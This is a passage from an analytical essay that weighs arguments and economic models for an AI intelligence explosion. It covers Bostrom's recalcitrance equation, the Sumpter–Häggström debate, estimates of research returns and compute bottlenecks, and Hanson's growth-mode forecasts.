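The percentages also depend on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore offers a version that does not refer to intelligence. It needs one ability that improves itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. This answers much of Kevin Kelly's complaint that intelligence has no single scale, because programming ability is much easier to define. But it also requires evidence that better programming brings better science or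 strategy, and Chalmers calls the extent of such correlations an open question.

Bostrom's 2014 version comes closer to an equation. He writes the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

where optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. This is nearly true by definition. To see how much depends on recalcitrance, let I be the system's intelligence and suppose that it does all its own design work, so that effort is proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, then dI/dt is proportional to I and growth is exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel and growth is only linear. If it falls in proportion to 1/I, then dI/dt is proportional to I², and the formula gives infinite intelligence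 at a finite date.

So the equation allows almost any speed until we specify how recalcitrance behaves. Bostrom gave several reasons why it might be low. A system that had just learned to read well could quickly absorb most of what people have written. If the software came late, plenty of fast hardware might also already be available to run it, which he called a hardware overhang. These causal arguments are sensible, but he had no measurements of recalcitrance, and the hardware overhang is larger if chips keep improving while programmers search for the software. The speed of the explosion therefore depends partly on a trend that plays no part in the conceptual argument.

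Chalmers' argument relies on hardware at the same point. He expects the later steps to be quick because the machines will run on hardware much faster than a brain. Electronic components certainly switch faster than neurons, but a machine built from them could still think slowly if each thought takes an enormous number of operations. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* quotes Good as expecting a millionfold speed advantage, approximately, and still thinking an ultraintelligent machine would have to be "ultraparallel".

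Chalmers can't drop the claims about speed, either. The economist Robin Hanson complained that the conclusion was too weak to matter. He argued that IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and cultural development adds more, so people would eventually become superintelligent without any AI. Chalmers replied that three points a decade comes to only 90 points in 300 years, far short of the gap between a human and a mouse. His reply works because his conclusion has a time limit. Removing that limit would make the argument much less vulnerable to the causal objection, but it would also tell us much less about what to expect.

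### Several routes at once

Muehlhauser and Salamon tried to support a claim about when human-level AI will arrive without relying on any one trend or method. They compared AI to eyes, which evolved many times by different routes. If researchers can reach human-level AI through better algorithms, larger datasets, neuroscience or emulation, a forecaster doesn't need to know which will work. They concluded that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and a good chance that superintelligence would follow.

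Having several routes helps a lot if they can fail separately. Suppose there are four, each with a 30% chance of success by 2100. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. If they all depend on the same unsolved problem, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is still 30%. A critic who thinks nobody understands what intelligence requires has reason to expect the failures to be linked, but doesn't know how closely, and so has no basis for a confident low estimate.

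Muehlhauser and Salamon also list more powerful hardware among the things that could speed AI up. They say that computers should be far more powerful in a few decades even if growth is slower than exponential. This forecast still relies on past growth, but it is modest enough that the usual objections to Kurzweil's curve hardly affect it.

### Sumpter and Häggström on far-off models

In October 2013 two mathematicians, David Sumpter and Olle Häggström, argued on Häggström's blog about whether such reasoning can tell us anything about the real future. In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) imagines a man in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time. The man predicts horseless chariots, then flying ones that drop bombs powerful enough to destroy cities. His neighbours tell him to get on with the harvest,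 and he builds a four-wheeled wagon to carry the crops.

The prediction eventually came true, but Sumpter says the neighbours were still right to call it nonsense. A passing chariot is good evidence that somebody could build a wagon and almost no evidence about flying bombers. He puts this in terms of Bayes' theorem. If D is the data, M₁ the model with the bombers and M₂ the model with the wagon, then

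P(M₁ | D) / P(M₂ | D) = [P(D | M₁) / P(D | M₂)] × [P(M₁) / P(M₂)]

The first bracket on the right is the Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than the other. Sumpter says it is far lower for the bombers once you allow for all the uncertain details in that model.

The formula doesn't quite support him. We are about equally likely to see chariots whether or not their distant descendants are bombers, so the Bayes factor is close to one and the data favour neither model. The bomber prediction is less probable because it contains more details that could be wrong, and this affects the second bracket, which is set before any chariots are observed. The two models also aren't really rivals, since people went on to build both wagons and bombers.

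Sumpter's stronger argument is that the data leave too many possibilities open. But this counts against each detailed story more than against a broad outcome that many of the stories share. Suppose there are 1,000 equally plausible models of the future of AI, each with a probability of 0.1%. If 600 of them include an intelligence explosion, the probability of an explosion is 60%, and if 20 of them do, it is 2%. Nobody knows how to count or weight the models, so Sumpter's argument leads to uncertainty, not to a low probability. He more or less agreed in the comments, where he wrote that some of his plausible models predicted an explosion and others didn't, and that he had never meant to call an explosion very unlikely.

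The Mesopotamian could also have noticed that birds fly. He could have learned from them, though not from the chariot, that a heavy object can stay in the air, but not that people were about 5,000 years away from flying. Brains similarly show that a physical object can be intelligent, but not when people will build one that is.

Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, first took Sumpter to be arguing that an intelligence explosion must be improbable because it is so much harder than the next steps in robotics. He answered that success at a much harder task can be nearly as probable as success at an easy one, and used his own running as an example. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon all 16 times he started it. Running 21 kilometres is far harder than running 500 metres, but he put his chance of finishing the next race at 0.97 and his chance of completing the first 500 metres at 0.995.

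This is enough to refute the inference, and would be even if the stretches of the race were independent. A runner with a 0.995 chance of completing each of 42 stretches would still have an 81% chance of finishing. But the chance for each stretch is high because running is familiar and every stretch is much like the last. If a project needs ten new inventions and each has an independent 50% chance, it succeeds about once in a thousand times. Häggström's example doesn't show which of these cases an intelligence explosion is more like, and he didn't claim that it did. Sumpter pointed out that the forecast for the race comes from a model that people have tested on Häggström and many other runners.

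A commenter offered rockets as a better comparison. In 1919 a sceptic could have said that a trip to the moon was hopeless because the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard struggled to make his rockets fly straight for ten metres. Engineers made the trip possible fifty years later by applying what they had learned from earlier rockets to each new one. The commenter admitted that nobody in 1919 could have known whether this was likely.

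Häggström also argued that a claim can be scientific even if nobody can test it directly. Scientists can't directly test claims about the climate many decades from now, but they derive them from parts they can test, including the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the way warmer air holds more water vapour, which causes further warming. He thought a hypothesis such as "an intelligence explosion is likely around 2100" could be scientific in the same way, though he stressed that its foundations were incomparably weaker. He had in mind data such as Moore's law, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on biases in human thinking.

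The comparison shows that a claim can be scientific even if nobody can test it yet. But climate scientists can measure their feedbacks. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, for example, the air cooled and dried, and researchers checked the fall in water vapour against their models. Häggström's list had no similar measurement of how much a more capable AI speeds up AI research. Without one, he couldn't derive an explosion from the rest of the list, let alone a date around 2100.

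Another commenter, Emil, added that Sweden briefly has temperatures like those predicted for 2100 at least once a year, so people know they are physically possible, whereas nobody has met a superintelligence. He has a point about minds far above the human level, but human brains already show that human-level minds are physically possible.

In reply, Sumpter said that the literature on the intelligence explosion had far too much theory for the amount of data behind it, whereas Darwin had spent five years sailing round the world and collecting observations before he sketched his tree of life. Researchers had plenty of data from brain scans, genetics and learning algorithms, but Sumpter saw no way to get from those to the probability of an explosion. Häggström said that the question was important enough to justify relying more on deduction than scientists usually do. Its importance is a good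 reason to study it, but doesn't make the available deductions more reliable.

Sumpter had the stronger argument on this point in 2013. His claim that the tested parts don't exist is weaker now that researchers have scaling laws and METR has tried to estimate how much AI sped up research at Anthropic. But climate scientists would not forecast a century of warming from a feedback they had measured that roughly.

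## Can the strength of the self-improvement loop be estimated without extrapolating?

Machines that design better machines produce an explosion only if each improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose a new AI system does research twice as fast as the system that designed it. If the next improvement of the same size requires three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long as the last, and progress slows. If it requires only one and a half times as much work, it takes three-quarters as long, and progress speeds up. Good's argument fits both cases, because in both each machine is better than the one that designed it.

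To predict an intelligence explosion without extrapolating a trend, a forecaster therefore has to know whether researchers improve faster than research gets harder. Philosophers have mostly argued about this in general terms, and economists have recently tried to quantify it.

### Thorstad's case for slow growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects that an intelligence explosion would require growth to stay fast after that point, while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude, and fast growth often stops much sooner. For example, world population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known model from 1960 predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026, but growth has since slowed and the population is now a little over eight billion.

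Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. For computer chips, Thorstad relies on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers had to put in about 18 times as much effort to keep Moore's law going. He thinks AIs doing research would face the same problem, because the easy discoveries run out whoever is looking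 for them.

Bottlenecks are another reason. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest at all, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. New hardware also requires mines, factories and power stations, which nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster.

Thorstad's objections to the evidence that Bostrom and Chalmers offered are convincing. The effort behind computing's 18-month doublings was far from constant, but Bostrom assumed it was roughly constant when he suggested that intelligence might get easier to improve as it rises. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the first years of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries, so it is weak evidence about the hundredth round of self-improvement.

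But research can get harder without slowing down. A commenter on the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper pointed out that the research output of AI systems could grow faster than the difficulty of the problems. Each doubling would then take more work than the last but still arrive sooner. According to the commenter, Thorstad overlooked this on his blog but not in the paper. The paper claims only that defenders of an explosion haven't shown that growth would stay fast.

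Another reader asked why the growth has to be sustained, since people could lose control within days of machines overtaking them. The reply in the thread was that a short burst would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. That answers the question about the singularity as Thorstad defines it, but it doesn't show that a short burst would be harmless.

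### When does each step take less time?

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that makes the commenter's point precise. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute, and let S be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

dA/dt = δ × S^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.5. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then each time efficiency doubles, the same researchers achieve a percentage growth rate about 30% lower than before.

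Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. As Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting this into Jones's equation and dividing by A gives

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, or equivalently, if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1.

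With β at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, r is 1.2, and each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, the first process passes every finite level within about 15 years, while the second slows down forever. Early on, the two are hard to tell apart. Three doublings take 2.8 years in the first case and 3.2 in the second, and noise in the data could easily hide that five-month difference.

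Equivalently, steady progress requires research input to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time efficiency doubles. The loop supplies a factor of two, which is more than enough if r is above 1 and too little if r is below 1.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1, because the switch from human to AI researchers could itself be a large jump. Suppose automation multiplies research input a hundredfold at once. With λ at 0.4, progress immediately becomes 6.3 times as fast. It then slows with every doubling of efficiency, but the first ten doublings take only about 2.2 years, compared with ten years at the old pace. Efficiency would rise a thousandfold without an explosion. *Rebooting the singularity*, a reply to recent sceptics co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, similarly defends a weak version of the singularity hypothesis alongside the strong one. It describes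 the weak version as nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend.

### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ and β separately. If research input and efficiency have both grown at steady exponential rates, Jones's equation implies that λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. So r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

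Thorstad's figures for chips imply that r is about 5, well above the threshold for acceleration, even though chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21.5 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose 18-fold, or by 4.2 doublings. Each doubling of transistor counts therefore took only about 14% more effort than the one before, so a workforce that doubled each time would have been far more than enough to sustain that pace.

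The example shows that falling research productivity can't settle the argument by itself, because an eighteen-fold fall may be large or small depending on how much progress it accompanied. It doesn't show that chips are about to cause an intelligence explosion, since transistor counts don't measure intelligence. The extra effort also included capital as well as labour, and AI researchers who think faster don't automatically supply factories.

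For AI software, the data are much worse. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, compares software progress in several areas of computing with growth in the number of human researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists the resulting range alongside estimates by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and adds his own.

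| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several | none given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | AI in general | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

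Most of the central values are slightly above 1, which is mild evidence for acceleration. But four of the six ranges include values both above and below 1, and the six estimates are not independent, because they share a method and some data.

A shared error would also shift every estimate in the table. If efficiency grew partly because researchers had more computers to experiment with, dividing efficiency growth by staff growth attributes to the researchers progress that the extra hardware made possible.

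### Do more researchers help without more computers?

AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute. If AI systems multiplied the number of researchers while the amount of compute stayed the same, many of those researchers would have to wait to run their experiments. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another.

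Suppose that compute K and researchers L contribute equally to begin with, and that research effort is

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1, and the number of researchers rises a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, so that careful thinking easily replaces experiments, effort rises about 270-fold. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and effort rises 32-fold. If σ is 0.5, effort only about doubles, and adding more researchers can't raise it past double. For any σ below 1, a fixed stock of computers caps research effort, so a loop that depends on extra researchers eventually stops accelerating.

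Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the staff and compute of four leading AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In the basic version, compute and researchers are good substitutes, so a self-improvement loop could run on fixed hardware. The other version assumes that useful experiments have to grow with the size of the best models. In that version the two inputs are complements, and the loop could not run without more hardware.

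The disagreement is more about how research works than about the data. If an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one, better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same computers. If researchers can only find out what works by training at the largest scale, better software doesn't let them run more experiments. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with scale is a reason to worry about the second possibility, because a small experiment would have understated the transformer's importance.

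Including compute also changes the estimates of r in the table. Tadepalli puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year in natural logarithms and growth in research staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year, which gives his r of 1.07. If research instead depends equally on staff and compute, with σ at 1, and research compute has grown 3.6-fold a year, like the compute for the largest training runs, then the combined input grew about 2.9-fold a year and r falls to 0.85. Acceleration would also require r to be above 2, because with compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research input only by a factor of the square root of two. The estimated r is far below that threshold. These assumptions are only illustrative, but they are no less reasonable than leaving compute out.

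*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks the loop into separate effects and multiplies them together. Two of its nine authors, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, describe the results in METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026). They are least sure how much the search for better algorithms speeds up as AI becomes more capable. An acceleration could fade because researchers run short of data, training compute, or compute for experiments. AI might also get better at research without getting better at much else. Cunningham and Whitfill don't find the evidence for any of these possibilities overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their own parameter estimates "very loose" and a first draft.

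### An explosion in 49% of simulations

Most estimates of r assume that AI already does all the research. In practice AI takes over some tasks before others, and Tadepalli asks what has to be true for progress to accelerate during that process. He distinguishes capability, the number of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do.

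Efficiency and capability both have to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other. If only efficiency improves, AI needs less computation for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which slows overall progress. AI that improves only in capability can do more tasks, but the same computers have to cover them all, so the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

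The human bottleneck is easiest to see by imagining unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research can be at most

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times as fast as with people alone, where σ now measures how easily one research task can substitute for another. If AI does nine-tenths of the tasks and σ is 0, so that tasks can't replace each other at all, the limit is a factor of ten. That is Thorstad's bottleneck. With σ at 0.61, which Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model of automation, the limit is about 370. Both are finite, but 370 would hardly reassure anyone who worries about fast progress. For progress to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over the remaining tasks.

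Nobody has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that tasks become rarer in a regular way as they get longer. In his baseline, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. He attributes 46% of horizon growth to software and the rest to compute. This gives returns for capability of 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, but with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The returns for efficiency, which correspond to the r in the table, are only 1.07.

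He then drew each uncertain input at random from a range of published values, 200,000 times, and counted how often both conditions held.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress keeps accelerating | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7% |

Tadepalli's 49% is near half because his estimate of efficiency returns is so close to the threshold, and he warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. In his baseline, lowering those returns by about 6% prevents an explosion.

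Whether the simulations explode depends most on the rate of efficiency growth. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs together would remove 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth explode, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Used by itself, Tadepalli's preferred source, which is based on falling prices for running open models, would give returns of about 1.4, while his lowest source would give about 0.1.

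The capability estimate is less certain than its distance from the threshold suggests. Tadepalli estimated how common long tasks are from 96 tasks that METR had collected to test AI systems. METR didn't choose them to represent a researcher's working week, and they include few of the long, collaborative projects that may be hardest to automate. He also used the growth of horizons since 2023, and METR's figures show that this growth depends heavily on the starting year.

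Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks, so progress could be slower than the model predicts. Progress could also be faster if AI took over the last human tasks or had better research judgement than any person. The model assumes that humans always keep some tasks, and it treats an AI with superhuman judgement only as a more efficient worker.

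### What the laboratories have measured

AI companies can observe the loop more directly because they know how their own researchers use AI. But most of what they publish is about how much work AI does, and checking the growth condition requires knowing how much faster research goes as a result.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff moved from writing all their own code, to copying snippets from chatbots, to using agents that write entire files. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. But if programmers spent a fifth of their time typing code and the rest deciding what to build and checking it, automating all the typing would speed them up by only 25%.

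Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright at Anthropic produced a broader measure by dividing the company's work on developing models into 378 kinds of task and weighting them by staff time. By that measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli's formula gives a rough estimate of how much such a share could speed up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and at no cost, and people did everything else as before, research would be at most 1.35 times as fast with σ at 0, and about 2.2 times as fast with σ at 0.61. AI also helps with tasks it doesn't lead, so the true figure could be higher. Even so, these numbers are hard to reconcile with the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic employees reported in informal polls. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR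 trial with early-2025 tools, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them faster.

The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August, according to a company chart reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Researchers presumably find the agents worth using, but spending is an input, and it would rise in the same way if the agents were producing experiments that lead nowhere.

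METR has tried to measure output on a small scale with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR used interviews with two leading contributors and an AI system's estimates to estimate that each 1% gain took people about 16 hours, most of which went into ideas that failed. A 33-fold gain is about 350 gains of 1%, so the whole effort took about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. When METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, they made only small contributions.

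This is close to the evidence the growth condition requires, because the goal stays fixed and METR can count both the gains and the work. If every 1% gain took 16 hours of work, ideas wouldn't be getting harder to find at all. But 16 hours is a very uncertain average over the whole contest. To estimate β, METR would need to know how much more work the latest gains took than the first. The AI models also started from a program that people had already improved dozens of times, so few easy improvements were left.

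The most direct evidence about acceleration is METR's measurement that AI alone sped up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. If Anthropic's software became between three and ten times as efficient over the year, the pace of progress rose by between 18% and 40% for each doubling of efficiency. In the worked example with r at 1.2, the pace rises by only 7% per doubling.

The loop at Anthropic appears much stronger than the estimates of r imply, but this comparison assumes that the capability index rises steadily with the logarithm of efficiency, which nobody has established. Researchers also first handed large parts of their work to agents during that year, so some of the speed-up may be a one-off gain.

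The term "recursive self-improvement" can mislead because, as METR's economists note, some people use it for any contribution AI makes to its own development, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A company can truthfully report self-improvement in the first sense even when its feedback loop is far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

### Applying human research to machine researchers

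All of these estimates rely on extrapolation. Kurzweil extended a curve of computing power, while an estimate of r divides one historical trend by another and assumes that the ratio will hold. Estimating r is an improvement because r describes a causal relationship, which a forecaster can use to work out what happens when AI replaces human researchers. But the data behind these estimates come almost entirely from periods when people did the research.

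The data also cover a much smaller range than the forecast. A research staff that grows 2.4-fold a year grows about 33-fold in four years. An explosion that made software a thousand times as efficient would multiply the AI workforce by a thousand, starting from a level that may already be far above today's. Nobody has seen whether λ stays the same when a research field grows that much in a few years. It could fall as millions of AI researchers try the same ideas, or rise because they share results instantly.

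In a discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a critic doubted that doubling the number of AI systems doubles research effort, because identical copies would have the same blind spots. The paper's co-author replied with a thought experiment about Ava, a talented researcher whom a company could duplicate. Hiring more people means settling for less able ones, but every copy of Ava would be as good as the original, and the copies could retrain in different subjects. The critic accepted this for a few copies but expected a company staffed entirely by Avas to become a "groupthink factory".

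A small shortfall in the research effort that extra copies add could be enough to make the critic right. Under the growth condition, if doubling the number of copies raises effective research input by a factor of 2^γ, progress accelerates when λγ is greater than β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, γ has to be above 0.83. If doubling the copies multiplies research effort by 1.7 instead of 2, progress therefore slows down instead of exploding. Historical data on human researchers can't distinguish these values, because human researchers have never been copied.

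Jones's equation is itself an assumption. Forethought's analysis shows that an explosion in the strict mathematical sense, with efficiency approaching infinity at a definite date, depends on how the growth rate behaves at every future level of A. Returns could weaken or improve later, so measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. For example, an ability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after is growing faster than exponentially, but it never becomes infinite if that pattern continues.

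The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers work in rounds. They have to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next. Forethought calls the length of a round the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many rounds fit into any period, so growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however much each round achieves. A round can take seconds when an agent rewrites the software around a model, but improving how developers train a new model takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

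A minimum generation time would still allow very fast progress. If each round multiplied efficiency by the same factor and rounds shrank from a year to a month before levelling off, growth would become exponential at twelve times its initial rate. Companies could report their generation times without assuming anything about future returns, and Forethought suggests that governments might require them to.

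Experiments could replace some of the remaining extrapolation. A company could give similar research teams the same amount of compute and different numbers of AI agents, then compare how much each team improves a model. That would show how well AI labour substitutes for compute at today's scale, which Whitfill and Wu could not determine from ten years of company records. Measuring β would take longer, because the teams would have to keep working on the same problem until the easy improvements ran out.

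## Which forecasting principles does each side invoke, and do they hold up?

Until someone runs such experiments, the measurements fit a slowdown about as well as an explosion. So both sides fall back on general rules of forecasting, such as trusting the record of similar cases or expecting things to change slowly. Good evidence supports some of these rules, but it comes mostly from forecasts of things like sales, costs and project deadlines.

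### Hanson's growth eras

An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out, while an inside view is based on the details of the case at hand. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives the example of Christmas shopping. People who picture where and how they will shop expect to finish earlier than they do, and they would predict more accurately by asking when they finished last year. People running a project also tend to predict its completion date less accurately than outsiders who know how similar projects went.

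Robin Hanson takes an outside view of the whole economy. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a model to 54 estimates of world output that go back two million years. Output grows exponentially within each era, or "mode", until a faster mode takes over. He combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

where a large a makes the switch sudden and an a close to zero makes it gradual. Before the human economy, he adds the growth of animal brains as a reference mode.

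| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings while it dominated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | unknown | 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

World output doubles about every 15 years. The model accounts for this rate by treating the slow transition to industry as only about half complete. If the next growth mode brings a similar speed-up, output will double every one to three weeks.

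Hanson's forecast is as dramatic as most predictions of an intelligence explosion, but his argument differs from Good's. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he suggests that the cause could be machines that do most mental work about as well as people and are cheap to copy, even if their intelligence doesn't keep rising.

Hanson is careful about how much the pattern proves, saying in an abstract of the paper that it "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. An answer in the comments on Yudkowsky's *The Weak Inside View* (2008) gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series breaks.

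Even that may be too confident, because so few jumps have happened. If the logarithms of the speed-ups all come from one normal distribution, the two jumps within the human economy give a 95% range for the next speed-up that runs from none at all to nearly 40,000-fold. Adding the jump from animal brains to hunting narrows the range to 48-fold to 650-fold. But most of that precision comes from the most doubtful case, since Hanson notes that brain size isn't directly comparable with economic output.

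The forecast also depends on the formula. Hanson tried a simple sum of four exponentials, which fitted almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. It splits the rise of industry into two smaller jumps, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from about three weeks to four years.

To test the models, Hanson fitted them to data up to 1900 and forecast the next hundred years. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold. Actual growth was 37-fold. But the industrial era was well under way by 1900, so this tests whether the models can follow a growth mode that has already begun rather than whether they can predict a new one.

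A harder test is to imagine a forecaster in 1700 who knew only about the jump from hunting to farming. Predicting another 250-fold speed-up would have given a doubling time of 3.7 years, within a factor of about four of today's 15 years. That is impressive for a forecast from a single precedent. But if the forecaster had also assumed that farming would last for as many doublings as hunting, the predicted transition to industry would have come around the year 3230, some 1,200 years later than in Hanson's model. Hanson also found his estimates of timing less reliable than those of growth rates.

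### Choosing the comparison class

Anyone who takes an outside view has to decide which past cases count as similar. Kurzweil treats the record of Moore's law as the obvious comparison, which implies steady doublings. Hanson compares the singularity to the arrival of farming and industry, which implies a sudden jump. Yudkowsky also mentions someone online who put the singularity among "beliefs in coming of a new world", a class with a success rate of zero.

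Hanson uses more than one reference class. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he compares the AI boom with earlier booms that came to little, and concludes that human-level AI is probably at least a century away. He also expects plenty of warning, because innovation usually comes in many small steps. He thus expects an enormous jump in growth based on economic history, and a long wait based on the history of AI. These conclusions are compatible, but someone who considered only one of the two histories would get a very different impression of the future.

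Yudkowsky suggests that an outside view, which predicts from similar past cases, should work less well when the new case differs from the old ones more than they differ from one another. The date someone finished their Christmas shopping last year is a good guide to when they will finish this year, because the two cases are very alike. One sign that a new case is too different is that people each pick a different "obvious" comparison. He admits that people also disagree about causal models, but he thinks they can at least check the proposed causes against evidence.

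The blog post *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* (2023) argues that forecasters must reason about causes before they can decide whether to extrapolate from past growth eras. Its example is whether a 100-megaton bomb dropped on New York would kill everyone on Earth. Past economic transitions took much longer than an explosion, but nobody would treat that as evidence about the bomb. We know to ignore the economic record here only because we already understand roughly what bombs do.

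Hanson replied in the comments that his critic offered no other basis for estimating how fast things would change. The complaint was fair, since knowing that a comparison is poor doesn't provide a better estimate. But if the comparison is poor enough, the forecast should have a wider range. Hanson's critic could also go wrong in the same way, by picking a causal story that happens to support an explosion.

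A more modest outside view is easier to defend. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes an "ignorance perspective" for people who don't trust any specific model of growth. On this view, growth has sped up a great deal over history and nobody fully understands why, so they should give some probability to its speeding up again. This argument doesn't require history to consist of separate growth modes, and *A note on historical economic growth* points out that the same record could reflect continuous acceleration. But that reading has also produced a wrong date. When Hanson fitted a continuously accelerating curve, it had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

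### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical regularity can fail when the behaviour behind it changes. His example was the Phillips curve, which showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. This suggested that a government could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. The data came from years when the American central bank was trying to keep inflation moderate. When the bank stopped trying, workers and employers came to expect inflation and planned for it, and the curve shifted. Lucas concluded that economists should model the behaviour that produces such curves.

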